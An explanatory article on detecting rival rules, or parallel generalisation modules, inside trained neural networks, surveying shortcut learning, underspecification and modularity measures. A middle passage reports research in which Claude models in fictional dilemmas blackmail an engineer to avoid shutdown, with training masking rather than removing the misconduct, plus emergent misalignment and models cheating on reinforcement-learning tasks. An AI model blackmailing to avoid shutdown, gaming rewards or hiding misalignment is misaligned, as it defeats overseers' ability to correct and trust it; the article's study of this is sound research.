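# Finding parallel generalisation modules in a trained neural network without labelled examples

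## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network learns from examples, and more than one rule can usually account for the same examples. Parallel generalisation modules are mechanisms inside one trained network that each give roughly the right answers on inputs like the training examples, but differ from each other on some other inputs. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, would like to detect these modules, separate them and understand what each one does. This is harder without a prior guess about what the rules are.

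Image classifiers provide a simple example. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to label synthetic pictures by shape. Each picture combined one of four shapes with one of four textures. In one condition, texture predicted the correct label so reliably that a network could score well using either cue. MiniViT, a small vision transformer, had an accuracy of 1.000 on test pictures that kept the usual pairing. On pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, its accuracy dropped to 0.038, and 93.7% of its answers were the texture's class.

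Other networks divided their predictions between the two cues. TinyPatchAttention was trained on handwritten digits whose texture always matched the label. On images where the digit and texture indicated different classes, it predicted the digit's class 48.0% of the time and the texture's class 40.1% of the time. Two mechanisms of similar strength could produce this result, but so could one mechanism that mixes the cues, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish them.

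### Weights, activations and circuits

A network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from each input using those weights, so they change with every picture or prompt. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over many examples. Those examples come from a population of inputs called the training distribution, and an input unlike that population is off-distribution. Generalisation here means the rule a network in effect applies to inputs it did not train on.

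*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's weights as implementing algorithms that transform activations step by step into an output. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces a given behaviour, although *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that nobody has settled where one circuit stops and another starts. The standard way to test what a part does is ablation, which means removing the part, or overwriting its activations with zeros or some other value, and then running the network again to see how the output changes.

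A single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction or region in activation space that represents some property of the input. The features overlap, which works because only a few are active at once. A rule built from such features would share its neurons with other rules, so ablating neurons one by one would damage several rules together.

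One critic of the hypothesis, Cammarata, revisits InceptionV1, an early image model that supplied much of the original evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes that evidence to flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. The essay offers this explanation as a working hypothesis. If it holds widely, one obstacle to finding modules is smaller than most researchers have assumed, though they would still need to work out which neurons belong to the same rule.

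### A network with two rules

A very small model makes the problem exact. Suppose a network sorts inputs into a positive and a negative class, and its score for the positive class on an input x is

z = a(x) + b(x),

where a(x) is the contribution of rule A and b(x) that of rule B. The network's probability for the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a positive score favours the positive class and a negative score favours the negative one. Let rule A read shape and rule B read texture.

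The two cues agree on every training input. Rule A contributes +2 or −2, and rule B contributes +3 or −3, both with the sign of the correct class. The score is therefore always +5 or −5, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.993. If the cues conflict, with a = +2 and b = −3, the score is −1, the probability of the positive class is 0.27, and the output follows rule B. If the designers wanted a shape classifier, the network would still classify by texture when the two cues conflict.

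Could this have been predicted from test results? Two other networks provide a comparison, each with a single rule scaled up to do the whole job.

| Network | Score on training inputs | Score when a = +2, b = −3 | Probability of the positive class in the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules: a + b | ±5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Rule A alone: 2.5 × a | ±5 | +5 | 0.993 |
| Rule B alone: (5/3) × b | ±5 | −5 | 0.007 |

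The three networks give identical scores on training inputs, and therefore identical probabilities, so they all have the same accuracy (100%) and the same loss. Neither measure can reveal that the first network contains two rules. Testing on a million fresh examples from the same population does not help, because the cues agree on those examples too.

In real classifiers, choosing by ordinary test accuracy can even favour those that do worse when the cues conflict. In another experiment, Park and colleagues fitted simple classifiers on top of ten fixed image representations and varied how often a digit's texture matched its label in training. When texture matched the label only at chance level, average accuracy was 0.617 on test images that preserved the training correlation and 0.589 on images that conflicted with it. When texture matched the label perfectly, the averages were 0.987 and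 0.005.

Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to a training procedure that can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain, and shows that these predictors can behave very differently in deployment. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that developers cannot use performance in the training domain to choose a model for other domains without further assumptions. That work concerns a choice among separate models, like the three rows of the table. When the rival rules are in parallel modules of one model, choosing a different model does not solve the problem, and the developer has to find the modules.

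Ablation would distinguish the three networks if the analyst knew which parts to remove. In the network with both rules, setting b to zero leaves scores of ±2. The probability of the correct class falls to 0.88, and every training answer is still right. Setting a to zero instead leaves scores of ±3 and a probability of 0.95. Setting both to zero leaves a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Two parts are redundant on an input when removing either one changes the output little but removing both changes it a lot. Rules A and B are redundant in this sense on the whole training set. In the network that uses only rule B, overwriting a changes nothing, while overwriting b destroys the classifier. But in a trained network the analyst sees only the total of a and b, and their computation may run through thousands of shared weights.

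### The questions of 2023

Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky, working together in a research training programme on AI alignment, set out the problem in 2023 as a series of questions, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Do useful, real-world networks learn several generalisations at once, in a single training run?
2. Can one tune these generalisations independently? More ambitiously, do distinct modules carry them out, running parallel and fully independent algorithms?
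3. Given guesses about how the modules should behave on specially built inputs, can a universal recipe find them?
4. Without such guesses, can one check whether a network contains several modules, then separate them and analyse each in an interpretable way?

In the two-rule example, the score is z = αa(x) + βb(x), where α and β both equal 1 in the trained network. The rules are independently tunable if some change to the weights alters α but not β, and another does the reverse. Doubling α changes the conflict score from −1 to +1, so the output follows shape. Accuracy on the training data stays at 100%, as it would for any positive α and β. If every change that weakened rule B also weakened rule A, the network's behaviour would still reflect two rules, but nobody could remove one and keep the other.

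Vaintrob and Rimsky therefore make the stronger claim about modules, a term with several competing definitions. A developer who fine-tunes a network on corrected examples may change its answers near those examples but leave the unwanted mechanism in place. Vaintrob and Rimsky hoped instead to break the mechanism itself, so that it could not act on any input. They answered yes to all four questions for suitably chosen small networks, but thought the unsupervised method was the part least likely to carry over to large ones.

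### How much the searcher knows

The difference between the last two questions lies in labelled probes. A labelled probe is an input, or a whole dataset, built by someone who already guesses a rule and knows what answer that rule would give. The picture with one class's shape and another's texture is a labelled probe. (In interpretability a "probe" is more often a small classifier that reads a concept off a network's activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that those classifiers, too, find only concepts that researchers were already looking for.)

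A search is supervised when the searcher has probes for every rule in question. In the two-rule example, the probes might be one set of pictures with shape but no texture (b = 0) and another with texture but no shape (a = 0). Comparing the network's behaviour on the two sets helps the searcher identify each rule.

In a semi-supervised search, the searcher knows one rule and looks for the rest. Someone who knew rule A and had located it could set a to zero, see that every training answer stayed correct, and infer that something else in the network can also produce those answers. They would still have to find out what it is. This setting is closest to that of a developer who knows which rule they intended and worries about another, although in a large model even the intended rule may be hard to locate.

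An unsupervised decomposition splits the network into parts without labelled probes for any of them. A searcher might still have the training pictures and their correct classes, but has no labels for the rules. Since the cues agree on all of those pictures, the evidence for two rules has to come from inside the network or from a further assumption. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between concept-based interpretability, where researchers propose a concept and look for matching components, and reverse engineering, where they decompose the network first and then work out what the components do. Much work on circuits falls between the two, since it takes a network apart but begins with a task that a researcher has chosen. Contrast-consistent search needs less supervision than an ordinary classifier on activations, but it still requires datasets with clear positive and negative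 cases.

Probes are hard to build well even when the guess is right. The standard test of shape against texture uses an image-stylisation program to paint one class's texture onto another's shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that traces of shape survive in the supposed texture cue, and that one cue often overpowers the other. People who tried to name the textures agreed only weakly. The usual score is also flawed, because it divides the number of shape answers by the total of shape and texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore gets the same 0.8 as a network that recognises 80% and 20%.

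Guessing the wrong feature does more harm than making a bad picture. Suppose a tester suspects that the two-rule network relies on colour, and builds pictures in which colour conflicts with shape but texture still agrees with shape. The network's score is ±5, as in training, which gives the label that matches shape 99.3% confidence. The tester concludes that the network follows shape, without finding out anything about texture.

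### Rules that no test looks for

The same thing can happen with a harmful rule. If it agrees with the intended rule on all the training data, neither training nor any test that resembles training will reveal it. Only an input on which the two rules disagree will expose it, and someone has to think of that input. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot fully capture how a model will act in unforeseen circumstances.

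In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an artificial case in a small language model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions in two ways, under the names Alice and Bob. Alice answered correctly when a question carried the tag "Distribution: A" and refused when it carried the tag for B; Bob did the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on A-tagged questions only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions with the B tag fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model now answered almost always as Alice. A developer who watched only the training tasks would have seen steady improvement. This case is easier than the one that matters here, since the researchers chose both behaviours and had the model name the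 one it was using. Each response also comes from either Alice or Bob, whereas in the case considered here rules A and B both contribute to every score.

Evidence from larger models is less clear. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which Anthropic's Claude models face fictional dilemmas and can, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on scenarios similar to the test cut the measured rate of misconduct from 22% to about 3% with the best version of the training data at the original scale, but it did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The result does not show that the models contained two mechanisms, since a single rule that training had changed only for similar scenarios would produce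 the same behaviour. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the network's internals.

Developers have a further reason to do so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

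## When one network holds several rules at once

Several parts of a network often contribute to the same answer. They implement rival rules only if each rule fits the training data on its own and the rules give different answers on some other input, as shape and texture do in the two-rule example. Rival rules in one set of weights are coexisting generalisations. If separate mechanisms carry them out, those mechanisms are parallel modules.

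### Four look-alikes

Some networks contain several copies of one rule. Suppose both parts of the small classifier read shape. On every picture, one contributes 2 and the other contributes 3 towards the same class. Removing either part would leave the training answers correct, as in the two-rule network, but the parts are not parallel modules because no input would make them favour different classes.

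In practice it can be hard to tell copies from rivals. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) studies transformers, the design behind most language models. It proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that when two sets of connections overlap very little but contribute almost equally to the output on every input of a task, each set can serve as a circuit for the task without losing accuracy. The theorem compares the sets only on the task's inputs, so two rules that match there but differ elsewhere would meet its conditions as well as two copies would.

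Specialists divide the inputs between them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock (8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour face). One network represented numbers as points on several circles. Some circles worked badly for pairs of numbers that lay opposite each other, and companion circles put those pairs side by side, though the companions had little influence by the end of training. Specialists do not count as parallel modules, because no specialist gives the trained behaviour across the whole training distribution.

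Stages act one after another. In *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), a small network learns to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). A neuron in a middle layer closely tracks the sum of squares, and later layers take the square root. Neither stage can produce the answer alone, so the stages are not parallel modules either.

Transformers contain attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when researchers ablate important heads, backup heads compensate by contributing more. These backups contribute little until then. A backup would count as a parallel module, rather than a spare copy, only if it followed a different rule that also fits the training data but gives different answers on other inputs.

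### Two rules for forming a question

The clearest evidence of rival rules in one network comes from grammar. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" Two rules give the right answer on every training example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. Given "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

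To look for both rules in one trained model, the researchers froze its weights and attached an on-off switch to each attention head, typically 48 in all. They then trained the switches, penalising every head left on. One search used 100 sentences on which the rules disagree and rewarded the hierarchical answer. Another rewarded right answers on the training data and wrong answers on those 100 sentences.

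Partway through training, the whole model gave the hierarchical answer to 30% of the test sentences on which the rules disagree. The first search found a subset of its heads that gave the hierarchical answer to all of these sentences. The second found a subset that gave it to none of them but scored 100% on ordinary test questions, as the linear rule would.

A search this flexible might construct a rule from unrelated parts of the network instead of finding one the network had learned. The searches failed on untrained networks, which is some evidence against this. A stronger control changed the training data. When the researchers trained a model with 10,000 extra examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a linear subset, even after trying 128 combinations of search settings. When the extra examples fit only the linear rule, they could not find the hierarchical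 subset. Both rules seem to form because the original training data fit both.

The linear subset became detectable after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole model scored only 5% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Both subsets remained detectable for most of training, even as the model's answers increasingly followed the hierarchical rule. A developer who watched only those answers might have concluded that the model had lost the linear rule.

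Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe a similar sequence in image classifiers. Networks trained on coloured handwritten digits pick up colour quickly, and the digit itself becomes the dominant cue only later. But their theory assumes that separate subnetworks handle the two cues, so it is not evidence that they do.

It is also unclear how separate the two grammar rules are. The searches switched off only attention heads, so both rules could rely on the same remaining layers and on some of the same heads. In models with one head per layer, neither search succeeded on average, although the whole model scored about 70% on the sentences that separate the rules. The searches also depended on labelled probes, since someone had to know both rules to write the 100 sentences.

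### Rules that share their parts

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) describe a similar experiment in *The Heuristic Core* that shows why separateness matters. They fine-tuned BERT, an older pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcut of answering yes when the sentences share many words works on much of the data, but it fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

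The researchers pruned away half of BERT's components, using 12 different random seeds. Every resulting subnetwork came within 3% of the full model's accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but on one type of tricky sentence their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Based on behaviour alone, BERT appeared to contain several rules that gave the same answers on familiar inputs and different answers on others.

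But nine attention heads appeared in all of the subnetworks, including much sparser ones that followed only the shortcut. Four of the nine attended to words that occur in both sentences. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed the shared heads from the full model, its accuracy on the tricky sentences fell sharply. The more general rule had developed from the shortcut and still used its results.

In the two-rule example, a developer can delete the texture rule and keep the shape rule, but in BERT, deleting the shortcut also damages the better rule. BERT's subnetworks generalise differently, but they are more like stages than parallel modules.

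### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues claimed that networks trained on one small task, addition modulo 59, learn different algorithms, sometimes several at once. Their networks place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. One network typically uses several circles with different frequencies.

The researchers described two ways to get from these circles to an answer. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs a and b, and gives each candidate answer c the score

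cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which leads to the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds to 8 and the second to 10. A Pizza network makes up for this by combining circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. Accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, and was 91.4% with three.

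Networks with ordinary, learnable attention tended towards the Clock algorithm, and networks with fixed, uniform attention towards the Pizza algorithm. Networks whose attention was in between might use some circles for the Clock and others for the Pizza.

Even a network that used both algorithms would not contain rival generalisations, because parallel modules must give different answers on at least some inputs. The two algorithms reach their answers differently, but both are meant to produce the same sum for every pair of numbers, and the task has no other inputs.

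Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms at all. They group all the neurons that share a frequency and study each group as one object. Earlier work had found that a neuron's input in the first layer after attention is well approximated by

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ set which values of a and b excite it most. If the two phases match in every neuron, the group's activity forms a flat disc, which is the Pizza's geometry. If the phases are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's circle cannot arise at this point under either condition.

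To check the phases in practice, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers excited each neuron most. If a neuron's phases match, that pair lies on the line a = b. In both attention designs the pairs lay close to this line, and the two designs' distributions were at least five times closer to each other than to that of a network built to keep the two numbers separate. A Clock model published by Zhong and colleagues had the same disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. For deeper networks, the researchers counted the holes in each layer's geometry, because a circle has a hole and a disc doesn't. Both attention designs went from discs to circles in much the same way.

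The two designs still differ in some ways. With learnable attention, a few neurons have an additional term that mixes the two inputs in the way the Clock requires. One of the original measures, which checks whether the output responds equally to small changes in either input's representation, also still differs between the designs on average. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rate that difference as very strong in their statistical table, although individual networks overlap. "The same algorithm" therefore fairly describes the overall geometry, but not every neuron.

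The reply also keeps the more relevant finding that one network runs several circuits in parallel, with different frequencies. The circuits are near-copies of one procedure with different weak spots. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still cites the 2023 work among its evidence that models can run several algorithms in tandem for one task, but after the reply, modular addition is weak support for that claim.

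### Modules that vote

Liu and colleagues made parallel parts easier to see by changing how a network trains. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, assigns each neuron a position in space and adds a cost for long connections:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × the sum of (length × |weight|) over all connections,

with a similar cost for each neuron's bias. The number λ sets how much the cost matters. The method also swaps neurons within a layer when that shortens the connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together.

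On modular addition with 59 numbers, the trained network split into three branches, visible in a drawing of its connections. The full network was 100% accurate, but removing one branch reduced accuracy to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the branch. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting that corrects errors.

With one of the three branches removed, the remaining two are wrong most of the time, so each branch must supply part of the evidence for the answer. If each could solve the task alone, accuracy would stay high after removing one. The training method also rewards networks for splitting into branches, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce such clean ones.

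### Redundancy in Geneformer

Removing parts in groups can show how much their effects overlap. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tried this on Geneformer, a transformer trained on data about which genes are active in individual cells. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into candidate features. It set features to zero, alone and in groups, and calculated

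ratio = effect of removing the group ÷ sum of the effects of removing each member alone.

The ratio of the joint effect of removing features to the sum of their individual effects is 1.0 for a single feature by definition. The median ratio was 0.74 for pairs from the same biological pathway, and the average was 0.59 for groups of three. At these ratios, if removing each feature alone had an effect of 1, removing two would have an effect of 1.48 and removing three an effect of about 1.77. Across eight groups of three, the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements.

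Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry redundant copies of the same information. This is a more natural interpretation than that they represent rival rules, because most of the groups came from a single pathway and Kendiukhov did not look for cells on which the features would lead to different predictions.

The ratios are weaker evidence for copies than they first appear. In the two-rule example, the ratio is about 3.2, measured by the drop in the probability of the correct class. Interchangeable copies would also give a ratio above 1, because each compensates for the loss of the other. A ratio below 1 means that the first removal has already done much of the damage, as happens when a later step needs both features at once. Kendiukhov takes the lack of larger joint effects as evidence against such steps, but these steps would make the joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate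 effects. The one group that mixed two pathways also had a ratio of 0.56, so the overlap may not be specific to features with related meanings. The safest conclusion is that the features' effects overlap.

### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

The data used to fine-tune a large language model can similarly fit more than one rule. A model trained on insecure code or risky financial advice may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The financial data fit both a narrow rule, to give bad advice about money, and a broad one, to give bad advice about anything.

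The broad rule seems to be easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work by Soligo and others that found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, using measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a better-behaved solution by changing only the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for runs that fitted the data at least as well as others but behaved better on general questions. The differences were small and shrank as the evaluation sample grew. Changing the schedule was not enough to find a narrow solution, though one may still exist.

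Narrow outcomes do occur under other conditions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). Some models showed the behaviour under many prompts, and others mainly under the one from training. The researchers measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others.

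Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt shifted the model's activations from their default state. Larger shifts correlated with narrower learning, at 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other. When they replaced some of the fine-tuned activations with those of the original model, they found that broad behaviours depended more on the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, which are the same under every prompt, while narrow behaviours depended more on the prompt's own tokens.

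Developers can also influence which solution training reaches. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, models learned to cheat on their tasks in 42–55% of cases. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour under a reference prompt reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

Fine-tuning can thus produce either a narrow or a broad solution, and it tends to produce the broad one unless the prompt or an added penalty favours the narrow one. But each of these models is a separate set of weights, like the single-rule networks in the first section's table. None of the experiments shows one model that holds both solutions at once.

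The broad solution may also be unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained much of why a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. Once response lengths were evened out, further training could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature, which an analyst would need to locate a module.

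### One mechanism for several tasks

Conversely, a network can use one mechanism for several tasks. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes an addition module in layer 18 of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The model uses the same module for ordinary sums and days of the week.

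The network represents each number on several circles, which record the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 6 + 8, the module computes a remainder of 0 for division by 2, and 4 for division by 5 and by 10. The circles work in parallel, but each determines only part of the answer, so they are not competing rules either.

When Goodfire altered the module's output, the model's predicted month changed to match. The researchers had to amplify the signals to many times their natural size, and they call their account incomplete. If their account is right, an analyst cannot assume that each task has its own mechanism. Removing this module to correct a mistake about months would probably disrupt ordinary arithmetic too.

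### Rival rules and duplicates

Only the question-formation models clearly contain rules that agree on the training distribution and diverge elsewhere, and nobody has shown that the mechanisms behind those rules are fully separate. BERT's subnetworks also diverge, but they share a core. Narrow and broad fine-tuning also produces diverging rules, but in different models. The circles in modular addition are duplicates, each compensating where the others are weak, and Geneformer shows at most duplication. The voting branches depend on one another to get the answer right, and Llama's addition module is a single mechanism that several tasks share, so neither is an example of diverging rules or duplication.

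## What counts as a module

The grammar models of Ahuja and colleagues contain two competing rules, but nobody has shown that separate mechanisms implement them. The evidence needed to show this depends on how a module is defined. Different researchers look for neurons that connect mostly to each other, neurons that behave alike, weights that suffice for a named task, or directions that span many neurons or weights. These definitions can divide the same network in different ways.

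### Neurons that connect mostly to each other

The structural definition treats a network as a graph. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made each neuron a node and gave each connection the absolute value of its weight. A module is then a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest. They scored each division into groups X₁, …, Xₖ by its normalised cut:

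n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the connections that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the connection weights of every neuron in the group. A low score means the groups are cleanly separated. Dividing the score by k gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group.

Finding the best division exactly takes too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. They computed k eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the connection weights, used each neuron's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates, and grouped neurons whose coordinates lay close together. They usually divided the network into 12 groups.

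Researchers trained one set of networks to recognise handwritten digits, using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then pruned 90% of the weights. The networks' average n-cut was 8.35, compared with 9.25 after the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. Training had created some structure, but a score of 8.35 across 12 groups means that about 70% of a typical group's connection weight still linked it to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, calls such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

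Two of the results are discouraging for anyone looking for rival rules. If different regions handled different kinds of input, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should divide more cleanly than a network trained on either. Filan and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, and the n-cut without dropout was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. When they divided networks into two groups, the natural choice for someone who suspects two rules, none of the 40 networks divided more cleanly than all of its shuffled versions.

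The definition is flawed because rescaling a network's weights can change its n-cut without changing its outputs. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Changing a ReLU neuron's incoming weight from 2 to 20 and its outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But if the outgoing connection crosses a border between groups, its contribution to the cut falls tenfold. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they had to prevent this rescaling by fixing the size of each neuron's incoming weights.

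### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Another common score, graph modularity, compares the connections inside groups with the number expected by chance:

Q = (1/M) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

M is the number of connections, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron i connects to neuron j and 0 otherwise. Pᵢⱼ is the probability that i would connect to j if the network were randomly rewired, with each neuron keeping the same number of connections. The last term is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 if not.

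Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used Q to ask how separate the wiring must be before two groups do separate jobs. They built a network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The subnetworks therefore needed to exchange only one bit, which should make it easy for each to specialise in its own digit. If p is the fraction of possible connections between them that exist, then

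Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which can never exceed 0.5.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see which digit it could identify from each subnetwork, counted how many of the weights needed to identify each digit were in each subnetwork, and measured how much each subnetwork's activity depended on its own digit. By the readout and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the subnetworks existed. By the weight count, it rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, the wiring is strongly modular, but the subnetworks may hardly specialise.

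Their later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), reports that specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network had few resources. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterable weights during training lowers accuracy and does not give the modules meaningful roles.

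Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, tested whether structural groups mattered to a network's performance and whether their neurons responded to consistent features of the input. Some groups passed, but not all, so an analyst who starts from the wiring still has to check what each group does.

### Neurons that behave alike

Neurons can also be grouped by their behaviour, ignoring the wiring. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared "upstream" measures of similarity, based on what neurons respond to, with "downstream" measures, based on what they affect. Each measure takes the absolute value of an average over inputs. In the normalised versions, two neurons that behave identically score 1.

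The table applies these measures to the two-rule example, where one neuron carries a and another carries b. In the formulas, h is a neuron's activity, x the input, y the output and L the loss.

| Measure | Type | Quantity averaged for neurons i and j | Similarity of the shape and texture neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | (hᵢ − mean hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean hⱼ) | 1 |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | ∂hᵢ/∂x · ∂hⱼ/∂x | Depends on the pixels that affect each |
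| Output sensitivity | Downstream | ∂y/∂hᵢ · ∂y/∂hⱼ | 1 |
| Loss curvature | Downstream | ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ | 1 |

Three of the four measures group the rival rules into one module, because the shape and texture neurons rise and fall together on every training picture and affect the same output in the same way. Only input sensitivity could distinguish them, if the neurons respond to different pixel changes.

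Lange and colleagues used these similarities in place of connection weights and looked for the grouping with the highest Q. Across 249 small digit classifiers, the upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. This makes sense because whether two neurons respond to the same stroke of a digit doesn't determine whether they support the same answer.

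Dropout raised Q more than any other setting they tried, although they had also expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, so a high Q can be a sign of duplication.

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, an early attempt from 2022, ran into similar trouble with two of Meta's OPT models, the larger of which had 2.7 billion parameters. The ideal demonstration would have been to strip a model down to the part that writes code, prompt it with Shakespeare and get code back. Graph measures did not suit the models' attention layers, so the project compared activations on ten texts: news articles, machine-learning papers and computer code. Activations were somewhat similar within the papers and within the code, but there was little similarity within the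 news articles. The project found no strong evidence for or against modules.

### Weights that do a named job

That demonstration relies on a functional definition, in which a module is whatever part of the network performs a particular task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, made this precise with masks, which are sets of trained on-off switches, one for every weight. The weights that stay on for a subtask are its module. Ahuja and colleagues later put similar switches on attention heads.

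Csordás and colleagues work with weights because two tasks can use the same neuron but different connections. In one experiment, they trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d. The networks learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights, although using one adder for both sums would have been more efficient. When the researchers deleted every weight needed for the first sum, a simple feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on that sum but stayed at 94% on the other. A recurrent network's accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. By the functional definition these are two modules, but they implement the same rule rather than rival rules.

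Masks can also find modules that training did not create. Béna and Goodman point out that a mask can pick out a well-performing subnetwork from a network with random weights, although masks performed substantially better on their trained networks.

Someone also has to name the subtask, which is a form of supervision. A mask trained on the ordinary pictures in the two-rule example could keep rule A, rule B or part of each, and the penalty for weights left on would favour whichever option used the fewest weights. The searcher would need labelled probes to isolate the shape rule.

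### Directions instead of neurons

Neither neurons nor individual weights need line up with the rules. Suppose the two-rule network has a hidden layer with two neurons,

p = a + 2b and q = 2a + b,

and the output is (p + q)/3, which equals a + b as before. Both neurons carry both rules.

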